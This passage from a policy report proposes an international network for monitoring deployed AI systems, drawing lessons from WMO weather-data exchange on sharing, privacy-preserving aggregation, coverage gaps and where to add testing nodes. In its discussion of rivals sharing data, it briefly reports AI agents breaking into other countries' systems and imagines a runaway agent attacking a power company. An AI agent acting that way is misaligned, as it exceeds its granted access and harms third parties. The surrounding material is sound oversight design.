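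A change of grader is easier to deal with, because a node that has saved its replies can have the new grader mark them again, whereas a weather station can't measure last year's air with a new thermometer. If the old grader accepted 90 of 100 replies and the new one accepts 85 of the same 100, the five-point fall comes from the change of grader, not from the assistant. Ideally the node would regrade the whole archive. If that costs too much, it can regrade a sample from each period, since the two graders may differ more on some kinds of reply than on others.

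The network shouldn't correct for a new model, however, because it is trying to measure that model's effect. The hub could keep one series that follows the product, whatever model it runs on, and shows what customers get. A second would follow each model version and end when the developer withdraws that version. The WMO's rule for moved stations is a reasonable guide to naming. After a small fix, Mshauri's app could keep its identifier and get a new version number, but a rebuilt product with a different purpose should get a new identifier.

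Developers often keep an old version available for a time after releasing a new one, which lets nodes test both on the same day. When a company replaces a model overnight, nodes have only the old model's saved replies and can't learn how it would have answered a new question. Nodes should therefore introduce new questions at a different time from a known model update where they can, so that they don't have to separate the effects of the two changes.

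Even careful conversions add some error. If each one is uncertain by two points and the errors are independent, a series that has passed through four changes is uncertain by about four points:

√4 × 2 = 4

A two-point improvement over ten years would then mean very little, even if every test had been large enough to detect it. The hub should publish the original scores and the date and size of each correction alongside the adjusted series, so later researchers can redo the conversions if they find a better method.

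## Agreeing what countries and companies must share

A common format makes an observation usable elsewhere, but whoever holds the observation must still be willing to share it. Weather services had exchanged observations for more than a century, but in the early 1990s some of them nearly stopped.

### How weather exchange nearly broke down

In the 1980s several governments, notably the British and American ones, pressed their weather services to recover some of their costs by charging for data. Meanwhile, private forecasters such as AccuWeather were growing, using data that public services gave away. Neil Gordon, who represented New Zealand at the WMO, told Eos that France was angry because its weather service sent observations to the United States for use in American models, and companies then used the results to sell services in France. The French might have stopped sending their data,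 and Gordon recalls, "We almost got to the point where data exchange was being shut off."

The WMO's congress debated the dispute in 1995, and some delegates feared that the organisation would collapse. They passed Resolution 40, which divided the data into two categories. Members would exchange "essential" data, needed to protect life and property, free of charge and without restrictions. They could put conditions on the rest, including limits on re-exporting it for commercial use. France could keep sharing its basic observations without giving foreign companies all its data.

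John Zillman, who became the WMO's president in 1994, says the negotiators were so frightened that they decided not to reopen the agreement, and it stood for two decades. Sue Barrell, an Australian meteorologist who led a review from 2019 to 2021, told Eos that the agreement's weakness was that it never made clear which data WMO members had to share.

Her group's answer was the Unified Data Policy, which the WMO adopted in October 2021 to replace three separate resolutions on weather, water and climate. Members must exchange core data freely. The WMO also urges them to exchange "recommended" data, though they may charge for it or limit its use. Adrian and colleagues explain that the detailed lists of data belong in the WMO's technical regulations, so members can add a new type of measurement without renegotiating the policy. The policy also covers companies and universities, whereas the older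 resolutions dealt only with exchange between national weather services. During a cyclone or similar disaster, it calls on everyone to share data freely, which Barrell describes as a moral rather than legal obligation.

Dividing data into two classes helped the exchange survive the war in Ukraine. When Russia stopped supplying radar data in 2022, some European agencies withheld data in return. But both sides kept exchanging essential observations, and a Russian delegate still attended the WMO's executive council a year later. If the rules had treated all data alike, each side might have had to choose between sharing everything and leaving.

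Private companies are harder to bring in. Spire, a firm with more than a hundred small satellites, sells observations to NOAA, the agency that runs the US weather service, under contracts worth $23.6 million in 2022. NOAA may pass the data to researchers but not to Spire's commercial competitors. Governments can pay extra for wider sharing, but the WMO can't require it. Petteri Taalas, then the WMO's secretary-general, warned that rich countries could buy data that poor countries can't afford. An AI node that bought usage figures from a market-research company could face the same restriction on sharing them, so its contract should at least let it share the totals.

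### Letting each country keep its own data

For about fifty years, weather data travelled through the Global Telecommunication System, a private network in which each centre stored messages and forwarded them to the next centre along a fixed route. Giraud, Tandy and colleagues (2021) report in *Modernizing Data Exchange for Earth System Monitoring and Prediction* that every centre had to maintain tables of routes, which couldn't keep up with the growing variety of data. Finding data took specialists, most of whom worked for well-resourced weather services. An online catalogue, begun in 2007, grew to more than 100,000 records, but users complained of broken links and searches that returned too many results.

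The WMO began operating a replacement, WIS 2.0, in 2025. Giraud and colleagues compare it to a WhatsApp group:

1. A weather service puts a new file on its own web server.
2. It publishes a short notice containing a link to the file.
3. Shared servers called global brokers pass the notice to everyone who has subscribed to that kind of data.
4. Other shared servers, called global caches, copy core data, so that a small country's server doesn't have to handle thousands of downloads.
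5. Recommended data can stay on the service's own server, which may require a password or a licence.

An AI network could copy this design almost unchanged. When the Kenyan node published its record of the wrong dose for a child, a Tanzanian node subscribed to Swahili health incidents would receive the notice within seconds. Its staff could read the core part of the record immediately, but they would have to request the saved conversation from the Kenyan node, whose staff could check who was asking and why.

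This arrangement also suits countries whose privacy laws limit sending personal data abroad. Instead of collecting the nodes' files, the hub could send them a query, such as how many reports since March involved wrong doses. Each node would search its own records and return a number.

But if the Kenyan server fails, nobody can get the restricted files. A node's operator might also alter an old record after its government complains. The WMO's caches only have to keep files for about a day, because forecasters have little use for yesterday's notices. An AI network would need a permanent archive of every version of the core records. For each restricted file, the archive could hold a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file's contents. If anyone later changed the file, the code would no longer match.

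### A core set and a restricted set for AI

Resolution 40's vagueness is a good reason to list the exact fields that members must share. A first version might look like this:

| Kind of data | Core: open to everyone | Restricted: shared on request or later |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled tests | Scores, number of questions, product, model version, language, date and method | Questions still in use, and replies that would reveal them |
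| Incident reports | Product, model version, type of failure, severity, country and month | The conversation, the exact place and the reporter's identity |
| Security weaknesses | A warning that one exists, and what users should do | How to exploit it |
| Exposure | Rounded monthly totals by country, language and version | Exact figures, and the names of business customers |
| Model updates | Date and version number | How the developer made the change |

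Nodes can produce the data in the first two rows, and part of the third, themselves. The last two rows depend mostly on companies. Of these, information about updates should be easier to obtain, since customers experience the effects of an update anyway. But most of the companies that Abraham and Bucknall studied published no central list of current versions.

Members will have several reasons to withhold data, and privacy is the strongest. Even without a name, a record may identify a patient if it mentions a rare disease, a small town and a date, so the core set gives only the country and month.

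Companies will also claim that some information is a trade secret. This is reasonable for a company's customer list or the instructions it has written for its assistant. It is a weaker reason to hide a version number, because without it nobody can tell whether an update caused a failure.

Some security details would help attackers. Security researchers commonly give a software maker about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and nodes could do the same. This works less well for open-weight models, because the developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded, so most users might still be exposed after 90 days. Nodes would have to decide case by case whether publishing the details would help those users more than their attackers.

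Governments may also withhold data out of national pride. A finance ministry may not want neighbours to know that its tax chatbot gives wrong answers, and a country with one successful AI company may want to protect its reputation. The network shouldn't accept pride as a reason, but it couldn't force anyone to report. Public health has a partial remedy. After China concealed the extent of the SARS outbreak in early 2003, countries revised the international health rules so that the World Health Organization could act on unofficial reports and ask the government to confirm them. Similarly, foreign nodes could test a product that its home government didn't want to report on, as long as it was on sale abroad, but they couldn't test a system that only government staff could use.

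The network should also follow the WMO in calling for wider sharing during disasters. If an AI agent were breaking into hospital computer systems in several countries, nodes would need the technical details the same day.

### How companies summarise private conversations

Exposure figures have to come largely from developers, who can't simply hand over their users' conversations. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published research on what people use their chatbots for, using software rather than people to read the conversations.

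Anthropic's tool is called Clio. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe roughly these steps:

1. An AI model reads each conversation in a sample and writes a short description, with instructions to leave out personal details.
2. Software converts the descriptions into numbers and groups similar ones.
3. A model gives each group a title and a summary.
4. The system removes groups that contain too few conversations or users.
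5. A model checks the remaining summaries for private information.
6. A model arranges the groups under broader headings for Anthropic's staff to browse.

The researchers ran Clio on a million conversations. The most common use was developing websites and apps, and care for the elderly came up more often in conversations in Japanese than in other languages. They then tested Clio on almost 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew, and it reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. Anthropic has since used Clio for its Economic Index, a series of reports that match conversations to the tasks of different occupations. Anthropic added comparisons between countries in September 2025.

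OpenAI's main study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), sorted messages into fixed categories instead of letting groups emerge from the data. It used a sample of about a million conversations. Software removed personal information, and a model labelled each message by topic and by whether it concerned work. No researcher read the messages. The team checked the model's labels against people's on a public collection of chatbot conversations. Messages unrelated to work grew from 53% of the total in June 2024 to 73% a year later.

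The same methods could count conversations about children's doses by month, language and model version, which is the figure the Kenyan node needed. OpenAI's approach suits this better because it uses the same categories each time, so analysts can compare one month with the next. Clio forms new groups on each run, and these may change, but it is more useful for discovering a kind of use that nobody had thought to count.

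Neither method is good at finding rare failures. Suppose an assistant gives a dangerous dose in 300 of 100 million conversations. A random sample of one million would contain about three of them:

300 × 1 million ÷ 100 million = 3

Clio would almost certainly discard such a small group to protect users' privacy. This rule removes the cases a safety investigator would most want to see, and it affects small countries and languages more than large ones.

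The model that writes the descriptions may also miss a mistake. If it treats the wrong dose as correct, it will record that a user asked for medical advice and received it. Even a perfect description covers only the conversation, so it can't show whether the nurse gave the dose.

Company studies of AI use leave out some users. The original Clio study covered Anthropic's free and individual paid accounts, and OpenAI's study covered consumer accounts, so neither would include a hospital's assistant. OpenAI also excluded users who said they were under 18 or had opted out of letting the company train on their conversations. Because each company chooses what to count and when to publish, outsiders can't rerun the analysis after a suspicious update.

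Surveys can show some of what happens outside the conversation. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), by a team from OpenAI and MIT, combined software analysis of more than three million conversations with a survey of over 4,000 users. A network could ask developers to count the same categories in the same month, then have an independent auditor check a sample of the labels inside each company.

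### Adding up figures without revealing them

A developer may refuse to publish its number of failures but be willing to contribute to an industry total. Secure aggregation makes that possible. Suppose developers A, B and C recorded 40, 25 and 10 wrong doses last month. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its figure and the other subtracts:

| Developer | True figure | Secret numbers | Figure it sends |
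|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | + 317 + 52 | 409 |
| B | 25 | − 317 + 808 | 516 |
| C | 10 | − 52 − 808 | −850 |
| Total | 75 | 0 | 75 |

The hub sees only the last column. When it adds the three figures, the secret numbers cancel out, so it learns that there were 75 failures but not how many each developer had. Real systems use much larger random numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so the figure a developer sends reveals nothing about the true one.

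The total doesn't help a hospital decide whether to stop using developer A's product, and the hub can't tell whether one developer has understated its figure. With only two developers, each could work out the other's number by subtracting its own from the total. Secure aggregation therefore suits exposure better than incidents. For example, it could have given Mengesha and colleagues a real industry figure for conversations about self-harm instead of an estimate based on OpenAI's.

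Even a total can reveal something about an individual. If a node publishes 12 incidents for a district, and then 13 after one more clinic joins, readers can tell that the new clinic reported one. Differential privacy prevents this by adding a small random number to each published figure. The formal rule limits how much one person's data can affect the chance of any result:

chance of a result with the person's data ≤ e^ε × chance of the same result without it

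Thestrength of the privacy protection is set by ε (epsilon), and smaller values protect people better. If ε is 0.5, including one person's report can make any particular result at most 1.65 times as likely, and the same limit applies to leaving it out.

In the standard method for counts, an ε of 0.5 keeps the published figure within 6 of the true one about 95% of the time, if each person contributes at most one report. This hardly changes a true count of 12,000, but a true count of 12 could appear as anything from 6 to 18, which would hide a doubling of incidents in a small country.

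Repeated publication also weakens the protection, because the values of ε add up. If the same person's data could affect 12 monthly figures, each with an ε of 0.5, the total would be 6 and the limit would rise from 1.65 to about 403, which is too high to guarantee much privacy. The node would have to add more noise each month or publish less often.

Clio doesn't offer this kind of formal guarantee, because it relies on minimum group sizes and on models following instructions. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar summarising system that satisfies differential privacy. A network could use such methods for public tables of exposure and let nodes see exact incident counts in confidence. Scheduled tests need no added noise, because they contain no private conversations.

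### What governments had agreed by late 2026

The United States and China, which develop the most capable models, agreed in 2026 to warn each other about serious incidents. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 20 September that Washington had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. Less than two weeks earlier, US agencies had accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by collecting their outputs, which China called "groundless" (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

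Both governments confirmed the channel after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month. The White House announced a channel for "SI incidents," while the Chinese version referred to "AI incidents." SI stands for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred term for AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). In a speech on 10 November, Bessent added that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Nine days later, Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI at a summit in Shenzhen (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026).

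Two days before the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. An incident in 1999 suggests why these details matter. After American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts. The new channel would also connect only the two governments, so a Kenyan hospital would receive a warning only if one of them chose to pass it on.

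The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which French president Emmanuel Macron organised on 9 November, brought in more countries and some companies. Its signatories committed to information sharing and early-warning systems, but in the detailed wording they only recognise the value of sharing timely information about serious incidents and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help."

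The list of signatories was still changing after the meeting. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) listed six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The next day, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, making nine governments, but omitted Japan's Sakana AI, leaving nine companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta hadn't signed, although Bessent took part in the discussions, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.

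Another passage in the declaration may be more useful to a network of nodes. The signatories agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. They also recognised that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science could help make results comparable between regions. The published findings would amount to a small set of core data. But the declaration doesn't define "non-sensitive," so the term has the same weakness Barrell found in "essential," and a company could withhold any result it disliked by calling it sensitive.

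On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). That timetable is ambitious, given that the WMO took about two years to revise its data policy even with an established exchange to build on.

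Specialised regulators may find it easier to begin. HealthAI, a non-profit in Geneva, runs a network where health regulators can share early warnings about AI tools and information on how those tools perform in use. Britain's medicines regulator joined as a founding member in June 2025. Health regulators can often demand evidence from a manufacturer before it sells a medical product, so they have more to share than a general AI office would. But their powers may not cover a general-purpose chatbot that a nurse consults on her phone. The pilot Singapore proposed in October would cover more kinds of AI, but it had no start date.

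### Do AI rivals need each other's data?

Whether AI developers and the countries behind them need each other's data, as weather services do, is disputed.

Sun Chenghao, a security researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that the United States and China both gain from sharing information in a crisis. He told Lim and Kok that an alert system doesn't require the two countries to trust each other first, only to acknowledge "shared vulnerabilities." If a runaway American agent broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack, and a quick explanation would benefit both sides.

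Events in 2026 support his view. OpenAI's agents broke into systems in other countries, and Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems before OpenAI did. So a developer sometimes needs reports from outsiders to learn what its models have done. Rival companies may also face the same attackers, so the first one attacked can warn the others.

However, OpenAI can build and sell ChatGPT without seeing Google's incident reports, whereas Australia needs other countries' observations to forecast next week's weather. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, thinks the US-Chinese channel is achievable but doubts that it will change much, because companies on both sides will keep pressing for an advantage. He also questions whether the two governments will use it effectively. Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development, arguing that a slowdown would help China catch up, according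 to Associated Press' *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026). Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected new American restrictions on AI chips to test relations again, just after the Shenzhen summit.

A simple example shows why companies might stay silent even if they would all gain from sharing. Suppose there are ten developers. Reporting a failure costs a developer 3 points in bad publicity and legal risk, and gives each of the other nine a warning worth 1 point. If all ten report one failure each, every developer comes out ahead:

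9 − 3 = 6

But a developer that doesn't report while the others do gets all 9 points. Each developer therefore does better by staying silent, whatever the others do, but if none of them report, they all get nothing.

Weather services could also take others' data without giving any, but they have usually had little reason to, because a temperature reading is not embarrassing to share and costs almost nothing to send once it has been taken. The exchange came under strain in the 1990s, when data began to be sold and some services feared that they were helping competitors. AI companies already hold data that has commercial value and could help their competitors.

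The network could encourage developers to report their own failures by giving those that do so detailed technical findings first. In the example, a developer that didn't report would then receive 0 points instead of 9, making reporting the better choice. The network should still send urgent warnings to every developer, because withholding them would endanger the customers of those that don't report. Legal protection for candid reports would make sharing less risky for companies, and compulsory reporting would give them less choice about whether to share.

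Most countries import nearly all their AI systems, so the failures their nodes find will usually be in foreign products, and publishing them would hurt national pride very little. A country with a small testing budget would also gain a great deal from its neighbours' results. These countries need each other's data, much as countries do in meteorology, and they could start exchanging test scores and incident reports without waiting for the United States, China or the developers. They would still lack reliable exposure figures, and they might have to infer many model updates from changes in the systems' replies.

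The two rival governments probably need to tell each other only about incidents that could spread across borders or look like an attack. They can exchange warnings about those while keeping most of their test results secret.

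## Finding the gaps and choosing where to add observers

Sharing can't help where nobody is observing. Weather services look for such gaps by comparing their stations with a binding minimum called the Global Basic Observing Network (GBON), which the WMO's congress established in 2021.

### A target anyone can check

Under GBON, each member must run land stations no more than 200 kilometres apart. These stations report pressure, temperature, humidity, wind, precipitation and, where relevant, snow depth every hour. EUCOS, an observing programme that European weather services share, publishes a map of how often its area meets this rule each month. WMO says balloon stations should be no more than 500 kilometres apart and report every 12 hours, and it prefers closer spacing where countries can manage it.

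These rules let a country work out how many stations it needs. Kenya covers about 580,000 square kilometres. If each station represents a square with sides as long as the maximum spacing, Kenya needs roughly:

580,000 ÷ 200² ≈ 15 surface stations

580,000 ÷ 500² ≈ 2 balloon stations

The surface stations should then deliver 15 × 24 = 360 reports a day, and a monitoring centre only has to count how many arrive.

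WMO's *Early Warnings for All* (2025) found that only 9% of members met both the surface and balloon requirements in the second quarter of 2025, while 29% met the surface requirement and 12% met the balloon requirement. None of the least developed countries, the UN's category for the poorest states, met both, though their number of compliant stations rose from 21 to 71 in the two years to May 2025.

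The Systematic Observations Financing Facility (SOFF) is a UN fund that pays for weather stations in poorer countries. According to the WMO baseline in SOFF's *Annual Programme Narrative Progress Report* (2026), 9% of the required surface stations and 13% of the required balloon stations in the least developed countries and small island states meet the standard. In 39 fragile and conflict-affected states, seven surface stations were reporting.

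The WMO also maps what each country would have to do to comply. Some need to build stations, but many could meet the surface requirement by reporting more often or by assigning existing stations to GBON. Not all existing stations report, and in 17% of member countries more than half send no data.

Climate stations in the Pacific have similar trouble. SPREP's *Pacific GCOS Station Reporting from April 2025 to March 2026* (2026), a review by the region's intergovernmental environment programme, covers 40 stations in 17 countries and territories. The WMO's monitoring system received 246 of the 480 monthly reports it expected, or 51%. It received all of New Caledonia's reports and 92% of Fiji's, but none from six countries and territories, including Kiribati and Tuvalu.

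The review couldn't determine whether the missing stations had broken down or their reports had been lost on the way. In the monthly records, however, five stations in Guam, the Marshall Islands and the Federated States of Micronesia were missing in exactly the same six months. That looks more like a shared communications or recording fault, which new instruments wouldn't fix, than five broken stations.

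### What replaces distance for AI

GBON can use distance to find gaps because nearby places usually have similar weather, so one station can represent the area around it. Distance is less useful for AI, because two people on the same street may use different products in different languages, while people in Nairobi and London may use the same product. A better measure is how well results from one setting predict results in another.

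Settings that share a model are close in this sense, but a difference in language can make them less so. Research cited in *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026) found that training a model in English to avoid biased or toxic replies carries over only partly to other languages, and that the extent depends on how much text in the other language the model learned from. The paper argues that detecting unsafe content in Taiwanese Mandarin takes knowledge of Taiwan's culture, so even countries that share a language may need separate tests.

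Grouping languages by continent doesn't work well either. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, compared Hausa and Swahili safety data from the same translation process. The Swahili data comfortably passed the process's own quality threshold, but the Hausa data fell below it. They also found no native-language material on self-harm or sexual content in the African-language collections they studied. A developer could truthfully say its safety data covered a dozen languages and still have nothing usable on suicide in one of them.

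Nodes could estimate the distance between languages from their own scheduled tests. Suppose a product is updated ten times, and after each update the changes in its Danish and Norwegian scores typically differ by one point, while the changes in Swahili and Hausa differ by eight. Danish tests could then usually stand in for Norwegian ones, with an occasional check, but Swahili tests would be a poor guide to Hausa. The nodes would have to test all four languages for a while to learn this.

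### Which countries and languages are missing

Incident databases cover some countries far better than others. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) examined two public repositories, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, in May 2024. The United States accounted for 46.9% of AIAAIC's 905 incidents, the United Kingdom for 6.5%, China for 5.9% and India for 2.3%.

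Differences in news coverage explain only part of this. In a sample of AI news compiled for *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Britain had 4,846 articles, Kenya 235 and Uganda 38. India had 4,957, slightly more than Britain, yet AIAAIC listed almost three times as many British incidents as Indian ones. Someone also has to notice a story and add it to a database, and few people do. Agarwal and Nene found that four named people had submitted about half of the incidents in the AI Incident Database.

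According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), those submissions come almost exclusively from English-language media, and such counts usually reflect reporting habits more than how often incidents happen. Tests are also skewed toward English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets (78.5%) were only in English. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites a review of nearly 300 publications that found the language gap growing, and criticizes earlier reviews for grouping African languages into a general "low-resource" category.

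The databases are also skewed towards certain sectors and companies. Media, entertainment, sport and the arts made up 21.3% of AIAAIC's 905 incidents. Health care wasn't among the top seven sectors, so it accounted for at most 35. Tesla and Facebook were the most frequently named operators in the AI Incident Database. *Whose Risks Count?* (late 2026) notes that databases built on media coverage still overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies.

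| | Best covered | Thinly covered | What local nodes could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | United States, 46.9% of AIAAIC incidents | India, 2.3%; no African country in the top seven | Reports from local clinics, schools and courts |
| Language | English, the only language in 78.5% of safety datasets | Hausa and many others | Tests that native speakers write and grade |
| Sector | Media and the arts, 21.3% | Health care, 3.9% at most | Reports from staff who use AI at work |
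| System | Products of large, English-speaking companies | Products of smaller and local companies | A list of the AI products on sale in each country |

Some harms are missing from incident reports everywhere. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analysed 1,331 incidents involving children, drawn from three repositories. Harms that build up slowly, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce a single event to report. None of the incidents included a child's own account. The study didn't record countries, so it can't show which regions are missing from the repositories.

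Mengesha and colleagues explain how a database can have no reports from a place where AI systems often fail. Somebody must detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, record it and report it. The database must then pick up the report and accept it as an incident. Disadvantages at each step multiply. Suppose an English-speaking victim's case has an 80% chance of passing each of the first five steps, and a Hausa-speaking victim's has a 50% chance:

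0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

0.5⁵ ≈ 3%

The database would then receive about ten times as many reports in English even if the harm were equally common in both languages.

### Turning the table into a target

An AI network could set a minimum like GBON's. For example, any product with more than 100,000 users in one language might need a full test every month, fluent graders and somewhere for users to report failures. The network could then label each gap with its remedy, as the WMO does. These entries are invented:

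| Setting | Current situation | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya, English, general chatbot | Full test every month | Nothing more |
| Kenya, Swahili, clinic assistant | Full test twice a year | More frequent tests |
| Nigeria, English, bank chatbot | A university tests it but keeps the results | An agreement to share |
| Nigeria, Hausa, general chatbot | Nobody tests it | A new observer |
| Nigeria, English, internal government assistant | Outsiders can't use it | Access, or reports from staff |

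Members would also have to agree on which products belong in the table. SPREP recommends checking whether all 40 Pacific stations were supposed to report, because a mistake in the list of expected stations makes the percentage wrong.

Filling every cell would be impractical, so the network would have to decide which gaps to fill first. Thirty countries with three languages, six sectors and five products each would give 2,700 combinations. If each combination needed 690 prompts a month and a person took two minutes to grade each reply, the network would need more than 400 full-time graders. AI judges could do some of the grading, but they were least reliable in some of the languages that most need testing.

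### How meteorologists value an extra observation

Weather services have to make similar choices. They use three methods to estimate how much an observation is worth:

1. Withhold some existing data, run the forecasts again and see how much worse they get.
2. Simulate readings from stations that don't exist yet and see how much they reduce uncertainty.
3. Work backwards from an improved forecast to estimate how much each reading contributed.

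In their ECMWF review *Methods for assessing the impact of current and future components*, Healy, Bormann and colleagues (2024) call experiments with real data the gold standard. But adding one instrument to a network that already has many makes little difference. A single extra microwave instrument on a satellite reduces the error of a five-day forecast by about 0.5%, and it takes at least 500 forecasts to distinguish that from chance.

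A simple calculation shows why. If the prior estimate and every observation have a typical error of 1, and the errors are independent, then combining the estimate with n observations gives an error of:

1 ÷ √(n + 1)

The first observation reduces the error from 1 to 0.71, but the eleventh reduces it only from 0.302 to 0.289. Removing one observer from a dense network may therefore seem harmless even when the network depends heavily on observers of that kind. For this reason, an older ECMWF study added satellite data to a smaller reference network instead of removing it from the full one. Healy and colleagues caution that this approach can exaggerate the value of new data.

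When airlines cut flights during the Covid pandemic, weather services lost many of the readings that aircraft normally send. Ingleby (2021), in *The importance of additional surface-based observations in data-sparse regions*, reports no obvious loss of forecast skill, but results suggested that forecasts for the upper part of the weather layer would have been better with the usual aircraft data.

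Working backwards is the easiest way to compare individual stations. Healy and colleagues found that in 2020, each reading from a surface station in the Pacific islands contributed more than four times as much to 24-hour forecasts as one from the United States or Europe. Ingleby reports that each isolated balloon station also contributes much more than one in a well-observed region. The method works only for forecasts up to about two days ahead. Its results for single readings are noisy, because only slightly more than half of readings improve the forecast.

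### What ECMWF's simulations showed

In 2025 ECMWF used simulated readings to estimate how much new stations in poorer countries would reduce uncertainty about the state of the atmosphere. ECMWF's *Impact experiments support initiative for more weather observations* describes eight scenarios with different combinations of surface, balloon and marine observations. ECMWF runs several versions of its analysis, each with slightly altered data and model settings, and wide differences between the versions indicate high uncertainty. The researchers added the simulated readings and measured how much closer together the versions became.

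Forecast uncertainty fell by more than 30% over Africa and by up to 20% in the Pacific, according to WMO's *Closing data gaps improves global forecasts* (2025). The largest reductions came where ECMWF had added the most stations. This is consistent with isolated stations being highly valuable, because twenty new stations together reduce uncertainty more than one does, even if each adds less than the one before.

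These percentages don't measure how much closer the forecasts would come to the real weather. Healy and colleagues point out that simulated readings can bring the versions closer together without making them more accurate. They also found that real and simulated readings from one group of satellites reduced uncertainty by similar amounts, which gives some confidence in the method. WMO's *Closing the gap in observations* turned the result into a claim that closing the gaps can reduce forecast errors by 30% in Africa and 20% in the Pacific, and SOFF's annual report makes a similar claim, but the experiments did not establish either claim.

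### Real balloons over West Africa

In an earlier campaign, researchers tested extra observations with real balloons, launching about 900 from 12 stations in Ivory Coast, Ghana, Benin and Nigeria from 15 June to 31 July 2016. For *The influence of DACCIWA radiosonde data on the quality of ECMWF analyses* (2020), van der Linden, Knippertz and colleagues ran ECMWF's forecasting system twice for those 47 days, once with all the usable balloon data and once with almost none of it.

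The balloons improved the initial estimate of the winds, but the benefit to forecasts of wind and temperature near the ground disappeared within 12 to 24 hours. It disappeared even though the test should have favoured the forecasts that used the balloon data, since the team judged both sets of forecasts against an analysis that included that data. Rainfall forecasts showed a slight improvement further inland.

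Van der Linden and colleagues mainly blame the forecasting model and the way it combines new readings with its prior estimate. The model was too cold and too dry near the ground, and the extra readings hardly corrected it. A 2006 campaign had produced a similar result over Africa, although one study of it found better forecasts over Europe two or three days later.

A recent simulation also suggests that more data has limited value when the model is weak. In a master's thesis from Karlsruhe, *Sensitivity of precipitation forecasts in tropical Africa to available observations*, Froidevaux (2025) tested simulated balloon networks of different densities. Balloons about 700 kilometres apart were enough to capture the large tropical waves that matter most for forecasts several days ahead. Reducing the spacing to 480 kilometres did little more to improve forecasts for tropical Africa beyond about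 four days, but it improved forecasts for Europe over all seven days. The thesis covers only one month, so 700 kilometres is a rough figure.

The West African balloons didn't improve forecasts the following week, but scientists can still use their measurements to find and fix the model's faults.

### Where to put the next node

An AI network should add nodes where many people use a system, little is known about how well it works, and somebody can interpret the results. A rough way to compare candidates is:

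value = users × reduction in uncertainty × chance of a usable result

Uncertainty here means how far the true failure rate might be from the network's estimate, in percentage points. The figures below are invented:

| Possible addition | Users | Uncertainty now | Uncertainty afterwards | Chance of a usable result | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another English-language node in the United States | 40 million | 1 point | 0.9 points | 95% | 3.8 million |
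| A Hausa node in Nigeria | 2 million | 15 points | 5 points | 80% | 16 million |
| A node for a small language with no trained graders | 300,000 | 20 points | 10 points | 20% | 0.6 million |

The Hausa node comes first despite having far fewer users than the American one, because the United States already has plenty of data. The small language has the greatest uncertainty, but a new node for it would collect replies that few people could grade. It would make more sense to train graders and write a reliable set of answers first. If that raised the chance of a usable result to 80%, the value would rise to 2.4 million.

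A node is also more likely to produce a usable result if it can identify the model version and obtain usage figures. Without this information, even well-documented failures are hard to interpret, much as good readings in West Africa went into a weather model that couldn't make full use of them.

The formula has two weaknesses. It treats all failures alike, so the network should give more weight to uses such as medicine, where a mistake can kill. It will also usually rank small languages last, however badly AI systems work in them. GBON avoids this problem by requiring stations according to land area, regardless of population. An AI network could likewise guarantee a small amount of testing for every language a product is sold in, and use the formula to distribute the rest.

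Small countries wouldn't each need a full node. In the Caribbean, the WMO's members have designed a shared balloon network and will judge its compliance collectively, because the islands are close together. Countries that use the same products in the same language could share testing staff, while each kept its own office for incident reports.

### Leaving out one node at a time

Once the network has a year or so of data, it can use the withholding method to find out what each node contributes. *The value of observations. I* describes a version of this for weather, in which researchers compared forecasts made with all the data, without the North Pacific and without the North Atlantic. For AI, the test could work like this:

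1. Remove one node's scores and incident reports from the records.
2. Estimate its monthly scores from its last score before the gap and the changes at the remaining nodes.
3. Compare the estimates with the scores it actually recorded.
4. Count the confirmed faults that the other nodes would have missed or found later.
5. Put the data back and repeat with the next node.

Suppose Kenya and Tanzania are the only nodes that test in Swahili. Each found four faults during the year, and three of them were the same. A Hausa node in Nigeria found five that no other node saw. The results might be:

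| Data left out | Typical error in the estimated scores | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 2 points | 1 |
| Tanzania | 2 points | 1 |
| Kenya and Tanzania | 9 points | 5 |
| Nigeria (Hausa) | 11 points | 5 |

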